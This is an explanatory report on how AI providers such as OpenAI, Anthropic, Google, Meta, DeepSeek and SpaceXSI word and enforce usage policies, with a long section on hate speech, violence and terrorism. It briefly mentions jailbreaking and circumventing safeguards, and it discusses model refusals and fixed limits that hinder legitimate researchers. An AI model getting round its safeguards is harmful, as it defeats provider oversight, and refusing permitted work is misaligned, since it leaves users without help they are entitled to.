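# What AI Providers' Usage Policies Prohibit, and How Monitoring and User Reports Enforce Them

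## What a usage policy is and whom it binds

A usage policy, often called an acceptable use policy, is the part of an AI provider's contract or licence that sets out what people may not do with its models. The provider is the company that runs or releases the model, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude. The policy prohibits serious crimes, such as producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or supporting terrorism, but also many activities that are legal in most places. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit real-money gambling and academic dishonesty, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits erotic chats. Someone who does one of these things breaks an agreement with the provider, and the usual penalty is losing some or all access to the product.

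### Three legal forms

Providers set out their usage rules in their terms of service, in a standalone document, or in the licence that comes with a downloadable model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, gathered the policies of 30 providers. Fifteen put the restrictions in their terms of service, as the image generator Midjourney did. Ten, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had a separate document, and five used a licence, as Meta did for its Llama 2 model.

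A usage policy published as a separate document has legal force only because a contract refers to it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which individuals accept by using ChatGPT, require them to follow the usage policies and let the company suspend or delete the account of anyone who doesn't. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also make the policy part of the contract. For businesses, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced by a newer version, incorporated the policy "by reference", without reprinting it. A customer who signed in May 2024 therefore agreed to both the existing policy and any updates Anthropic might make later.

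A licence works differently, because there may be no account to suspend. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are available to copy) can run it where the provider can't see how it is used, but the licence's conditions still apply to the copy. The same conditions can cover many models, and Klyman cites a count of more than 3,000 on the sharing site Hugging Face that used the Llama 2 licence.

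### Four things a usage policy is easily confused with

These policies overlap with criminal law but go further. Anthropic bans any use that violates applicable law, so a single act can be both a crime and a breach of contract, and the company reports CSAM to the authorities. But Anthropic also counts anyone under 18 as a child "regardless of jurisdiction", and both companies forbid customers to train rival models on their outputs without permission, a rule that protects a commercial interest more than public safety. The standard of proof is also much lower, since Anthropic reserves the right to act when it suspects that a user may have broken the policy, whereas a criminal court has to establish guilt.

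A model behaviour policy, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describes how the model should respond. Klyman distinguishes it from a usage policy, which applies to the user's behaviour rather than the model's. Many providers, for example, train their models to be polite without forbidding users to ask for something rude. A model's refusal of a request is therefore poor evidence that the user did anything wrong. Anthropic now says that running into one of its automatic blocks "does not by itself indicate a violation". A user can also violate the usage policy without triggering a refusal. Claude might write a pleasant hotel review for someone who then posts it under fifty invented names, which breaks the ban on fake reviews.

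A model card, the description a provider publishes alongside a model, typically lists intended and "out-of-scope" uses. These lists look similar to those in a usage policy, but they are only advice. Klyman notes that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences and terms of service generally don't refer to them.

Social networks' content rules govern what people publish, while a usage policy also covers what someone generates in private and never shares. Anthropic's ban on sexualising minors extends to fiction and to roleplay with the model, where the only audience may be the user. Klyman finds one of the closest analogues in public libraries' rules for 3D printers, some of which forbid patrons to print untraceable guns or swastikas. Those rules also restrict what people make. Usage policies can cover publication too, as in Anthropic's ban on running networks of fake news outlets.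 OpenAI's terms also require users to follow a separate sharing and publication policy alongside the usage policies.

### Who has to follow it

Anthropic applies its policy to anyone who submits inputs to its products. The policy lists individuals using its apps, developers and businesses, customers who access Claude through a cloud company or reseller, and the end users of products that other companies build on Claude. A developer here is the business or person who builds such a product.

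Individuals and developers agree to the rules directly. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), for instance, bound developers from the moment they signed up. But a policy can also apply to end users who have never heard of the provider. A student using a homework app may have no account with the company whose model answers the questions, and may not know which company that is. Anthropic requires consumer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but the disclosure need not name Anthropic or Claude.

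This works because the provider can put pressure on the developer. Under Anthropic's 2024 commercial terms, a business customer had to make reasonable efforts to keep its own users within the policy and answer reasonable requests for information about who it was and how it was using the service. If any user of the product broke the rules, Anthropic could suspend the customer's access. The customer also had to defend Anthropic against legal claims that outside parties brought over its users' violations. If the student in the example had used the homework app to write threats, the app's maker, which held the contract, could have had its access suspended.

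Companies that pass on access to the model itself face a stricter rule. OpenAI requires services that let third parties use its models directly to get its approval first, but exempts apps that merely have one of its models built in. Anthropic forbids unauthorised reselling. Such intermediaries presumably make it harder for a provider to tell who is asking for what. Software agents carry out tasks with some independence, but Anthropic still holds users accountable for what the agents they build or deploy do through browsers and other tools.

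Some requirements apply only to particular uses. A company that has Claude screen job applicants or recommend whether to grant a loan must have a qualified person review the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must tell the affected individual that AI played a part. The policy permits these uses only under those conditions, so a company that skips either one violates the policy.

The published text is also only the default, so readers can't assume that it binds a defence ministry as it binds an ordinary user. Anthropic may sign contracts with government customers that tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants specific partners case-by-case exceptions, which hold only for the approved partner, use and conditions. Cloud companies that distribute models often have custom contracts too, and Klyman found it unclear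 how far these change the public rules.

### From rule to correction

Providers enforce a usage policy in several steps. First, an automated system flags a conversation, often with a classifier (a model that scores how likely content is to fall under a prohibited category), or a user or outsider reports it. People or further automated checks then review the case. If the provider finds a violation, it takes an enforcement action, which can range from a warning to a ban, and for some material it reports the case to the authorities. Finally, it may use the case to improve how the model or its filters handle similar requests.

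Usage policies can also shape how a model is trained. Klyman points to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which describes removing some policy-violating material from the training data and training the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice.

### Laws that require a policy

Providers write these rules themselves and mostly choose their content. When Klyman surveyed the law in 2024, the European Union's AI Act required providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build the model into their own systems. The Act did not require providers to enforce the policies or to address any particular use in them. American companies had made a weaker, voluntary commitment to the US government to report publicly which uses of their models were appropriate and which were not.

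China went much further. Its interim measures on generative AI, adopted in July 2023, required providers to act against users who engage in illegal activities by warning them, limiting functions, or suspending or ending the service. Regulatory guidance from February 2024 then listed 31 safety risks that providers must prohibit, including subverting state power and spreading "false and harmful information". A Chinese provider's policy therefore serves partly to apply state rules. Klyman's account predates two years of lawmaking, so the details may have changed, but the contrast between a duty to disclose and a duty to police users is still useful.

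### How OpenAI's policy changed

OpenAI began by vetting applications one at a time. The changelog at the foot of its usage policies goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. In March 2021 it added detailed case-by-case requirements. By that November the policies listed uses that OpenAI would almost always approve and uses that it disallowed, and in March 2022 the company reorganised the rules under the heading "App Review".

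OpenAI ended its requirement that developers get approval before launch in two steps. From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for approval, provided they complied with the policies. On 9 November, OpenAI dropped registration and announced that it would monitor for violations using both automated and manual methods. ChatGPT came out three weeks later. OpenAI had previously judged products before the public used them, but enforcement now depended entirely on finding misuse in the traffic.

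The later entries mostly describe changes to how the rules are organized. In February 2023 OpenAI merged its separate policies on use cases and content. In January 2024 it added guidance for specific services, and in October 2025 it moved to one set of rules for all its products and services.

OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), a short summary of the version that took effect on 20 November 2026, describes several of the newest changes as clarifications. That is partly fair, because the company's terms already barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models. But the new text is far more specific. It covers labels, rankings and the selection of training data, and it applies even to someone who does not train the resulting model. A smaller edit may matter to more people. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" in sensitive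 areas without human review. The 2026 version replaces "decisions" with "actions", defined to include transactions and submissions, which fits products that now carry out tasks as well as give answers.

OpenAI has also brought back prior approval for narrower groups. National security, intelligence and law enforcement users now need its review, as do services that resell direct access to its models.

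### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's published policy has never included an equivalent of app review. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect on 15 September 2023, had one list of prohibited uses for everyone and a second list for businesses. In a revision effective 6 June 2024, Anthropic renamed the document and merged the two lists into "Universal Usage Standards" (*Updating our Usage Policy*, 2024). The revision also set conditions for high-risk uses such as medical and legal guidance, and let organisations build products for minors if they added safeguards. Another version followed on 26 June 2024.

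Anthropic's rules on politics changed considerably between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 its ban on campaigning and lobbying was in the list of rules for businesses. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) applied the ban to all users and widened it to cover promoting any candidate, party, issue or position. Users complained that this got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, and *Usage policy update* (2025) announced that Anthropic would restrict only uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that targeted voters. That version took effect on 15 September 2025. The current version, effective 12 November 2026, loosens the rules further. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) found that the ban on personalised vote targeting had disappeared. OpenAI still prohibits political campaigning and lobbying outright, so a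 campaign volunteer drafting an honest leaflet can comply with Anthropic's policy but breach OpenAI's.

Anthropic expanded other parts of its policy. The 2025 revision added a section on attacks against computers and networks, after the company had seen its models used for them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest edits as clarifications. It attributes a new section on deceptive campaigns to similar misuse by state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms, which had been using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic had already banned this, but the rules were scattered over four sections. The 2026 text also adds controls for hardware that acts without human approval, and a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards the models.

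The sentence on enforcement has also changed. In 2024 and 2025 Anthropic wrote that it might act if it learned that a user had violated the policy. Now it may act if it suspects that a user may have done so. Rijo correctly reads this as a lower threshold for acting. Warnings, which Rijo lists among the newly added responses, were in the 2023 text but not in the 2024 one. The lower threshold is less new for businesses than it looks, because Anthropic's commercial terms of May 2024 already allowed it to suspend a customer if it reasonably believed that someone was breaking the rules.

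## How the prohibitions are worded

Most prohibitions in a usage policy combine a subject matter with a verb, and some add a purpose or an exception. Anthropic's rule against unmasking anonymous people applies only when someone does it "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". Without that condition, the rule would also apply to a historian trying to work out who wrote an unsigned pamphlet. Providers ban roughly the same subjects but word the bans differently enough that a request can break one policy and comply with another.

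### Verbs and purposes

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that "relates to" child sexual abuse, but it forbids content about terrorism only if it "facilitates" terrorism. A history of a terrorist group relates to terrorism without facilitating it. Anthropic's policy also uses different verbs for different subjects. Users may not "depict" sex acts, even in a tender scene in a literary novel, but they may write about graphic violence, as in a war novel, if they don't "promote, trivialize, or glorify" it.

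OpenAI's usage policies often name a prohibited activity without a verb to specify what users may not do. The main list completes the sentence "you cannot use our services for" with entries such as "terrorism or violence" and "real money gambling". Readers have to work out what counts as using a chatbot "for" gambling. Placing bets clearly does, but it is unclear whether writing payroll software for a licensed casino does.

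Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which comes with a downloadable model, by contrast uses a long list of verbs. Users may not "engage in, promote, generate, contribute to, encourage, plan, incite, or further" illegal activity or content, including violence and terrorism. The eight verbs cover most forms of involvement, but the clause applies only to what is illegal, which depends on the country.

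DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese provider, also bans content based on its likely effects. Its terms prohibit content that "may" embarrass or upset another person, whether or not the user meant to, so they could cover a frank restaurant review.

Four of Google's five rules on deception require bad intent, ending with the words "in order to deceive". Anthropic's ban on false or misleading health information has no such condition, so a student who posts an honest mistake about vitamins breaks it on a literal reading. Requiring intent would protect that student, but the provider would then have to judge what someone meant from a few lines of text. Anthropic's rules on hacking mostly avoid this problem because they depend on whether the system's owner gave permission, which a user can at least document.

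### Rules on content, use and conduct

Klyman notes that rules on content generally apply to requests to generate prohibited material, and that models will still classify such material if asked. For example, a user who pastes in a threatening letter and asks how serious it sounds is not asking the model to write a threat.

Rules on use cover what people do with a model's output, even if the output itself is harmless. A summary of a tenant's payment history is harmless, but a landlord who lets the model use it to decide on an eviction may well break the policy. Providers' rules on such high-stakes decisions are similar for unfavourable decisions but differ for favourable ones. Suppose an insurer's system pays a claim in full without an employee reviewing it. Google restricts only automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact", so the insurer complies. Where the law permits, Anthropic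 exempts paying a claim from human review, though it requires review of a reduced payment. OpenAI requires human review of any high-stakes action that materially affects someone, and DeepSeek requires it for any use of outputs with a legal or material impact, so the insurer breaks both policies.

The strictest wording on high-stakes automated decisions is in SpaceXSI (2026), which prohibits them without mentioning an exception for human review. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, is the company behind the Grok chatbot. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports that Musk merged the company into SpaceX and renamed it SpaceXSI in October 2026, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence".

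Anthropic has widened its requirements, which in 2025 covered only outputs that reached consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. They now apply to anyone who uses Claude for a recommendation in any of eleven listed areas, including a company that uses it internally to decide which employees to promote.

Rules on conduct protect the service, and people can break them without producing anything harmful. Someone who opens a new account after a ban violates Anthropic's policy even if their requests are harmless. OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" applies even to well-meaning researchers. SpaceXSI forbids stripping watermarks from outputs, and DeepSeek forbids removing its labels for AI-generated content. Providers disagree about whether users may train other models on their outputs. DeepSeek allows it, while SpaceXSI bans it for building a competitor.

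The policies' headings are a poor guide to these differences. SpaceXSI lists jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) under "Comply with the law", although it is often legal. Anthropic lists sustained cruelty towards its models next to bullying and self-harm, not with the other rules on platform abuse. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that the cruelty rule targets extreme cases, not frustration or criticism, and that the main response will be to have Claude end the conversation.

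### Exceptions and approved access

Of the three largest American providers, only Google has a general exception. It "may make exceptions" for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. Google added this language when it rewrote the policy in December 2024. *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described the rewrite as a simplification that introduced no new policies and left enforcement unchanged. Without the exception, artists would have little basis in the policy for defending their work. But the word "may" leaves the decision to Google, and the policy provides no way to request an exception in advance.

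OpenAI has no equivalent for ordinary users. It considers exceptions for partners case by case, looking at who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Some restrictions still apply after approval. For example, national security customers must preserve human judgment over the use of force. Klyman cites reporting that OpenAI's policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses altogether until the company deleted that line in January 2024.

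Anthropic writes its exceptions into individual rules. The section on hacking permits security research on systems the user owns or has permission to test, and the section on disinformation permits clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. The surveillance section exempts journalism and content moderation, provided that nobody uses them for the purposes the section prohibits.

Anthropic's verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, change the automatic blocks for approved applicants but leave the prohibitions the same. For example, a security tester working with a client's permission already complies with the policy, and verification mainly keeps the filters from blocking the work. Anthropic's tailored government contracts, however, change the restrictions themselves.

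SpaceXSI allows people to circumvent its safeguards only if they belong to an official red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) or have written consent. Approval in advance gives more certainty than Google's exception does, but it suits organisations with lawyers and a defined project better than individuals such as novelists, who are unlikely to become OpenAI "partners".

### Klyman's count, and what has changed since

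Klyman's 2024 study is still a useful baseline for how much these policies vary. He read the 30 policies line by line and listed each distinct thing they prohibited, grouping prohibitions by subject, so generating, promoting and distributing spam all counted as "spam". On a second pass, he marked a category as present in a policy only if the policy used nearly identical language. This produced a grid of 30 developers by 127 categories.

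Misinformation and harassment were the most common subjects, each in 26 policies. Privacy, discrimination and harm to children followed with 21 each. Fewer policies explicitly restricted political content (nine), weapons (seven), surveillance (seven) or plagiarism (four). Anthropic had the most restrictions, with 69, ahead of OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere with 46 each. Writer, a small American company, had 14, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six.

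Klyman suggests that some developers may care more about political and reputational risk than about harm or legal liability, since more policies mention misinformation than CSAM. The counts are weak evidence for that, because all 30 policies prohibit unlawful content, which includes CSAM even when they don't name it. Much misinformation is legal, so a provider that wants to ban it has to name it. A policy with more restrictions isn't necessarily stricter, either. Developers of downloadable models averaged 24.5 restrictions against 20 for the others, and one explanation Klyman offers is that a developer gives up little by publishing a long list it can't enforce against individuals.

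Some of the gaps have since closed. Klyman listed xAI's Grok-1 among models released without a policy, but xAI now has one. In 2024 only four policies named eating disorders. Anthropic's and OpenAI's were not among them, but both now do. DeepSeek, by contrast, has since dropped some prohibitions. Klyman quoted its ban on "subverting state power" and "overthrowing the socialist system", and counted it among the developers that forbade building a competing service. DeepSeek's English terms of March 2026 do not list such state interests, though they still prohibit violating "regulatory policies". They also explicitly allow users to train other models on its outputs.

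*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers' texts from November 2025. All five prohibited illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, endangering children and abusing the platform. Only Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google had specific rules against sexually explicit content. The paper found Anthropic's terms the most extensive, but it used them as the template for checking the other four, which favours that result. It also recorded no rule on weapons for xAI, whereas xAI's August 2026 text prohibits developing biological and chemical weapons.

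A provider can also have two sets of rules for similar models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists military use among the restrictions in DeepSeek's licence for downloadable models. The terms for DeepSeek's hosted service don't mention military use.

### One speech, three requesters

Suppose three people ask for the same rousing speech urging young men to join an armed extremist movement. A novelist wants it for a villain, a content moderator to test a filter, and a propagandist to post online. The results of applying the six policies literally are as follows.

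| Policy | Key wording | Novelist | Moderator | Propagandist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Content that "facilitates" violent extremism | Probably needs the artistic exception | Probably needs the scientific or public-benefit exception | Violates |
| OpenAI | Use "for" terrorism or violence | Probably complies | Probably complies | Violates |
| Anthropic | "Incite, facilitate, or promote" | Probably complies | Probably complies | Violates |
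| SpaceXSI | "Pro-terrorist activities" | Probably complies | Probably complies | Violates |
| Meta | "Promote" or "generate" illegal activity or content | Complies unless the speech is itself illegal | Complies unless the speech is itself illegal | Violates |
| DeepSeek | "Generate" content that "glorifies" violence | Violates | Violates | Violates |

Google's rule depends on what the content does. A speech good enough to recruit people arguably facilitates extremism no matter who asked for it, so the novelist would need an exception. The word "for" in OpenAI's rule refers to the user's purpose, which is to write a book or build a filter. Someone could also read "terrorism or violence" as a list of forbidden topics, but that reading would prohibit history essays as well as the novelist's request.

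Anthropic's text is harder to interpret than it appears in the table. The novelist isn't promoting extremism, but a finished speech could facilitate it. The policy explicitly exempts disclosed fiction from a rule on impersonation and includes fiction in its rule on sexualising minors, but its rule on extremism doesn't mention fiction. The exemption for content moderation doesn't cover the moderator, because it applies only to the section on surveillance.

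DeepSeek bans generating content that glorifies violence, which a villain's speech of this kind does by design. Its only exemption for parody concerns impersonation. If enforced literally, the rule would bar much published fiction. The moderator could avoid the problem by pasting in a real speech and asking the model to rate it, since the model would then generate nothing that glorifies violence.

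A policy based on purpose treats a novelist fairly, but a propagandist can claim to be writing a novel, and the provider may receive identical requests from both. Basing the policy on content makes it harder to evade this way, but penalises the novelist. Google restricts content but makes exceptions for purpose, so it still has to judge whether users are telling the truth about their purpose.

### Short rules or long ones

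Providers also have to choose between a few broad rules and many specific ones. Broad rules cover harms that nobody has thought of yet. Klyman notes that a ban on anything illegal keeps a policy up to date because the ban changes whenever the law does. Short rules are also easier to read, which matters because most people don't read terms. Detailed lists go out of date faster. When Claude began acting as an agent, Anthropic published a separate page of examples, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*. The examples include click farming and filing abuse reports in bulk, but Anthropic describes the list as non-exhaustive and plans to add to it.

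The first argument for specific rules is fairness, because people responsible for following rules need to know what they mean. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and found that users alone were responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules. They risked losing their accounts if they failed, although they had no control over how the model worked. Davidson and colleagues found that unclear terms left researchers guessing whether their interpretation matched the company's intent.

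Broad wording can also block useful work. Klyman gives the example of Meta's policy for Llama 2, which prohibited uses that risked death or injury, including the operation of "heavy machinery", but did not define the term. A robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands would plausibly have violated the policy. Anthropic's latest rules address the same danger by setting conditions. When Claude controls dangerous equipment without human approval, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time, and something other than the model must enforce limits on speed and force. Household devices that can cause nothing worse than inconvenience are exempt. These rules are much longer, but the robotics company can tell what it has to do. Anthropic's old ban on political campaigning, since narrowed, was also too broad for some legitimate work.

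Specific rules help with enforcement too. Klyman notes that a filter for content glorifying violence needs different data from a filter for malware, so a provider has to break a broad rule into parts before it can automate enforcement.

Anthropic's policy is long but can still apply broadly. Each list of prohibitions begins "This includes", so the items are examples and don't limit the rule. The policy gives users more guidance than OpenAI's does, but not much more protection if Anthropic decides that something unlisted also counts.

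A company may also keep its detailed rules private. *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn, described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on acceptable chatbot behaviour. The document permitted chatbots to flirt with children, and Meta removed those passages only after Reuters asked about them. Although these rules were for the model rather than for users, they show the risk of letting only staff and contractors see the details, because outsiders can challenge a bad rule much sooner if it is published.

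The case for publishing specific rules, with a broad clause to cover what they miss, looks stronger on balance, but it rests on argument and examples. Klyman, Davidson and Pandit all studied documents rather than users, so their work can't show whether people who get the longer text break fewer rules.

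## Hate speech, violence and terrorism

All the large providers forbid people to use their models for violence, and most also forbid hatred, but they rarely define those words. Readers have to infer much of the meaning from the law and ordinary usage. The terms also overlap. To see how they differ, suppose that several opponents of a new mosque each ask a chatbot for help.

### Telling the terms apart

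One opponent wants a leaflet that calls Muslims vermin. This is hate speech, which attacks people for a protected attribute such as race, religion or disability. A leaflet calling the town's planners vermin would be abusive but not hate speech, because being a planner isn't a protected attribute. Most definitions also allow criticism of a religion's doctrines, as opposed to its followers.

A landlord near the site asks the chatbot to sort rental applications so that Muslim families come last. This is discrimination, treating people worse because of a protected attribute, even without any hostile words. Anthropic bans discriminatory practices in general. OpenAI and Google have no general ban, so they would have to rely on narrower rules, such as those on housing decisions, or on the sorting being illegal.

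Harassment targets a particular person, for any reason, and is usually repeated. Fifty messages mocking an imam's divorce are harassment even if none mentions religion. Google also bans content that facilitates "the insulting of others", which, read literally, covers even a single rude poem about a friend.

A letter telling an imam that his mosque will burn unless he leaves is a threat, while a post urging the neighbours to burn it is incitement, because it addresses the people who might do the burning. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government in the United States can punish incitement only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors in a threats case must show at least that the speaker recklessly ignored how threatening the words would seem. The usage policies contain neither condition, so a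 call to burn the mosque next year violates Google's ban on incitement, though an American court might well protect it.

Glorifying violence means praising it without asking anyone to repeat it, as in a poem celebrating a man who burned down a mosque ten years ago. Anthropic's ban on glorifying violence covers only graphic violence, but the poem might also "promote" extremism, which it bans separately. Google restricts only content that "facilitates" violence, so it has a weaker case against the poem.

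Violent extremism means supporting or using violence in the service of an ideology. Someone who burns a mosque to drive Muslims out of the country is a violent extremist, but an equally dangerous arsonist with no ideological motive is not. Most legal definitions of terrorism are narrower because they also require an aim of intimidating a population or coercing a government. Policies tend to ban the two together, so a provider seldom has to decide which one applies.

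Material support is help for an organisation rather than for a particular attack. Keeping the accounts of a group that burns mosques would count, although the spreadsheet is harmless. American law makes it a crime to knowingly give a designated foreign terrorist organisation money, training, expert advice or most other services. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied this even to teaching such groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. Anthropic uses the phrase more broadly, to cover "organizations or individuals associated with" extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour, whether or not any government has listed them. Read literally, the rule could apply to a charity that finds housing for former neo-Nazis, though Anthropic presumably doesn't intend that.

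The three largest American providers cover these terms unevenly.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | "Hateful behavior", undefined | Only "hate-based violence" | "Hatred or hate speech", undefined |
| Discrimination | Banned, with a list of attributes | No general ban | No general ban |
| Harassment | "Shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass" | "Harassment, or defamation" | "Harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse" and insults |
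| Threats | Covered by "intimidation" | "Threats" | Covered by "intimidation" |
| Incitement | Of extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour | Not named | "Incitement of violence" |
| Glorification | Of graphic violence | Not named | Not named |
| Extremism and terrorism | Both named | Terrorism only | Both named |
| Material support | Banned | Not named | Not named |

The gaps matter most for hatred that stops short of violence. For example, an essay could argue that one ethnic group is naturally inferior to another without threatening anyone, urging an attack or singling out an individual. Anthropic and Google can treat that essay as hateful, but nothing on OpenAI's list clearly covers it. ChatGPT may still decline to write it.

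### Which attributes count

Anthropic's policy is the only one of the three that lists protected attributes: race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste and disability. The list begins with "including," so it may cover other attributes. It appears in the rule on discrimination, but the rule on "hateful behavior" has no list, so readers can only assume that the same attributes apply there.

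Other lists of protected attributes differ. Meta's rules for Facebook and Instagram, as revised in January 2025, also name gender identity and serious disease. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, requires states to prohibit certain advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred. A 2008 European Union decision requires member states to criminalise public incitement to hatred on grounds of race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Mocking people for a disability could therefore count as hate speech under Meta's list, and probably under Anthropic's, but neither the covenant nor the EU decision requires states to prohibit it. None of the four lists includes age as a separate attribute.

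Because Google and OpenAI don't list protected groups, they have more freedom to deal with new targets of abuse. But a comedian can't tell from their policies whether jokes about pensioners or country people count as hate speech or as insults.

### Who counts as a terrorist

The most obvious way to identify terrorists is to use an official list. The US State Department designates foreign terrorist organisations, and the UN Security Council keeps a sanctions list that includes al-Qaida and Islamic State. Such lists are public and have legal force, and a provider that uses them doesn't have to judge every conflict itself.

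Government terrorist lists also reflect foreign policy. Nelson Mandela and his party, the African National Congress, faced American travel restrictions under terrorism rules until 2008, long after his term as South Africa's president. In July 2025 the United States revoked its terrorist designation of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, whose leader had become president of Syria. A provider that relied only on the American list would have changed its treatment of the group immediately, although the group's past had not changed. Lists also differ between governments. The United States lists all of Hezbollah, while the European Union listed only its military wing in 2013.

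Terrorist lists also leave out some violent groups and people. The State Department's list covers only foreign organisations, so it can't include an American militia, however violent, though Canada added the Proud Boys, a far-right group founded in the United States, to its list in 2021. Lists of organisations can also miss lone attackers, who may not belong to any group.

The technology industry has tried to fill some of these gaps through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Members share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos so that others can find copies. The Forum at first accepted material only from groups on the UN list, so most of it was Islamist. In 2021 it widened the criteria to include attackers' manifestos and branded terrorist publications from other movements. It also has separate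 labels for imminent threats, graphic violence against defenceless people, glorification, and recruitment or instruction.

Judging material by both who made it and what it does works better than either test alone, because it distinguishes a news photograph of an Islamic State flag from a recruitment video. But the Forum's members keep their own definitions and decide for themselves what to remove. The fingerprints in the database identify only existing files, so they can miss a new recruitment speech written by a chatbot.

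None of the three usage policies adopts the Forum's criteria or names a government list. The providers may have no better definition to use, since UN members have failed for decades to agree on a comprehensive convention against terrorism, partly because they disagree about how to treat struggles against foreign occupation.

### Hard cases

The three policies restrict purposes and effects and contain no list of forbidden words. For example, a teacher who pastes in a propaganda poster from the 1930s and asks the chatbot to explain the slur on it complies with all three. The answer has to discuss the word, but nobody is using it to attack anyone. If there were any doubt, Google's exception for educational material would help.

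Coded hate speech can look harmless. Neo-Nazis use the number 88 to mean "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. A request for a T-shirt slogan with an 88 in it might come from a neo-Nazi or from someone born in 1988. A rule against hateful content covers the code in principle, but only the rest of the conversation can show who is asking.

Describing incitement doesn't incite anyone, so a request for the history of a massacre is easier to judge than it looks. For example, a historian might ask for an account of the broadcasts during the Rwandan genocide of 1994 that called Tutsi people cockroaches and encouraged listeners to kill them. Denial is harder to judge, because an essay claiming that the genocide never happened can be calm and free of slurs. Anthropic can rely on a separate ban on misleading information about events. Google has no equally general rule on false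 history, so it would probably have to treat the essay as hate speech.

Fiction is harder to defend when it involves real people. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described chatbots on the site Character.AI that users had modelled on real serial killers and school shooters. It called the practice distasteful but warned against exaggerating its role in causing violence, since many users may simply be curious. A provider could reasonably allow a conversation about such a killer's motives, but a persona that gloated over named victims would conflict with Anthropic's ban on celebrating the suffering of individuals.

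Support for an armed resistance movement is probably the hardest case. In May 2021, Myanmar's military rulers, who had seized power that February, declared the People's Defence Force a terrorist group. A supporter abroad might ask an AI model to write a fundraising appeal for the force. Anthropic prohibits promoting "any act of violence or intimidation" against people or property, with no exception for war or self-defence. Read literally, the rule would also cover an appeal for a regular army defending its country against invasion. OpenAI's ban on using its services "for" violence is no clearer. A list of designated terrorist groups wouldn't settle the matter, because the provider would first have to decide whether to follow Myanmar's list or someone else's.

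### Questions about past attacks

People ask chatbots about past attacks when they are writing essays or following the news, and would-be attackers ask similar questions. In its April 2026 statement *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI said ChatGPT would discuss violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, but leave out detailed instructions that could help someone commit it. OpenAI also noted that a message that looks harmless alone can seem more worrying as part of a long conversation.

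OpenAI went considerably further on 30 October 2026. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about mass attacks and the people who carried them out, even if the detail is available elsewhere online. ChatGPT won't reconstruct an attack, including by explaining what weapons the attacker used or how they obtained them. It will also avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks caused. Users can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, and how to recognise warning signs.

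OpenAI says the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", but its usage policy depends heavily on purpose. A criminologist comparing how school shooters got their guns complies with the policy, but ChatGPT won't help with much of the comparison.

Other parts of the announcement do depend on signs of intent. Constantin reported that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Teenagers face a stricter limit on practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question looks harmless.

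Nobody can get around a fixed limit by posing as a criminologist, and the limit may also make it less convenient for would-be attackers to study earlier ones as models. But public inquiries and newspapers often publish the withheld facts, so a determined person can still find them. The limit is fairly certain to hinder researchers and journalists, and its benefit depends on how many dangerous people would give up looking.

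### Tests of hateful output

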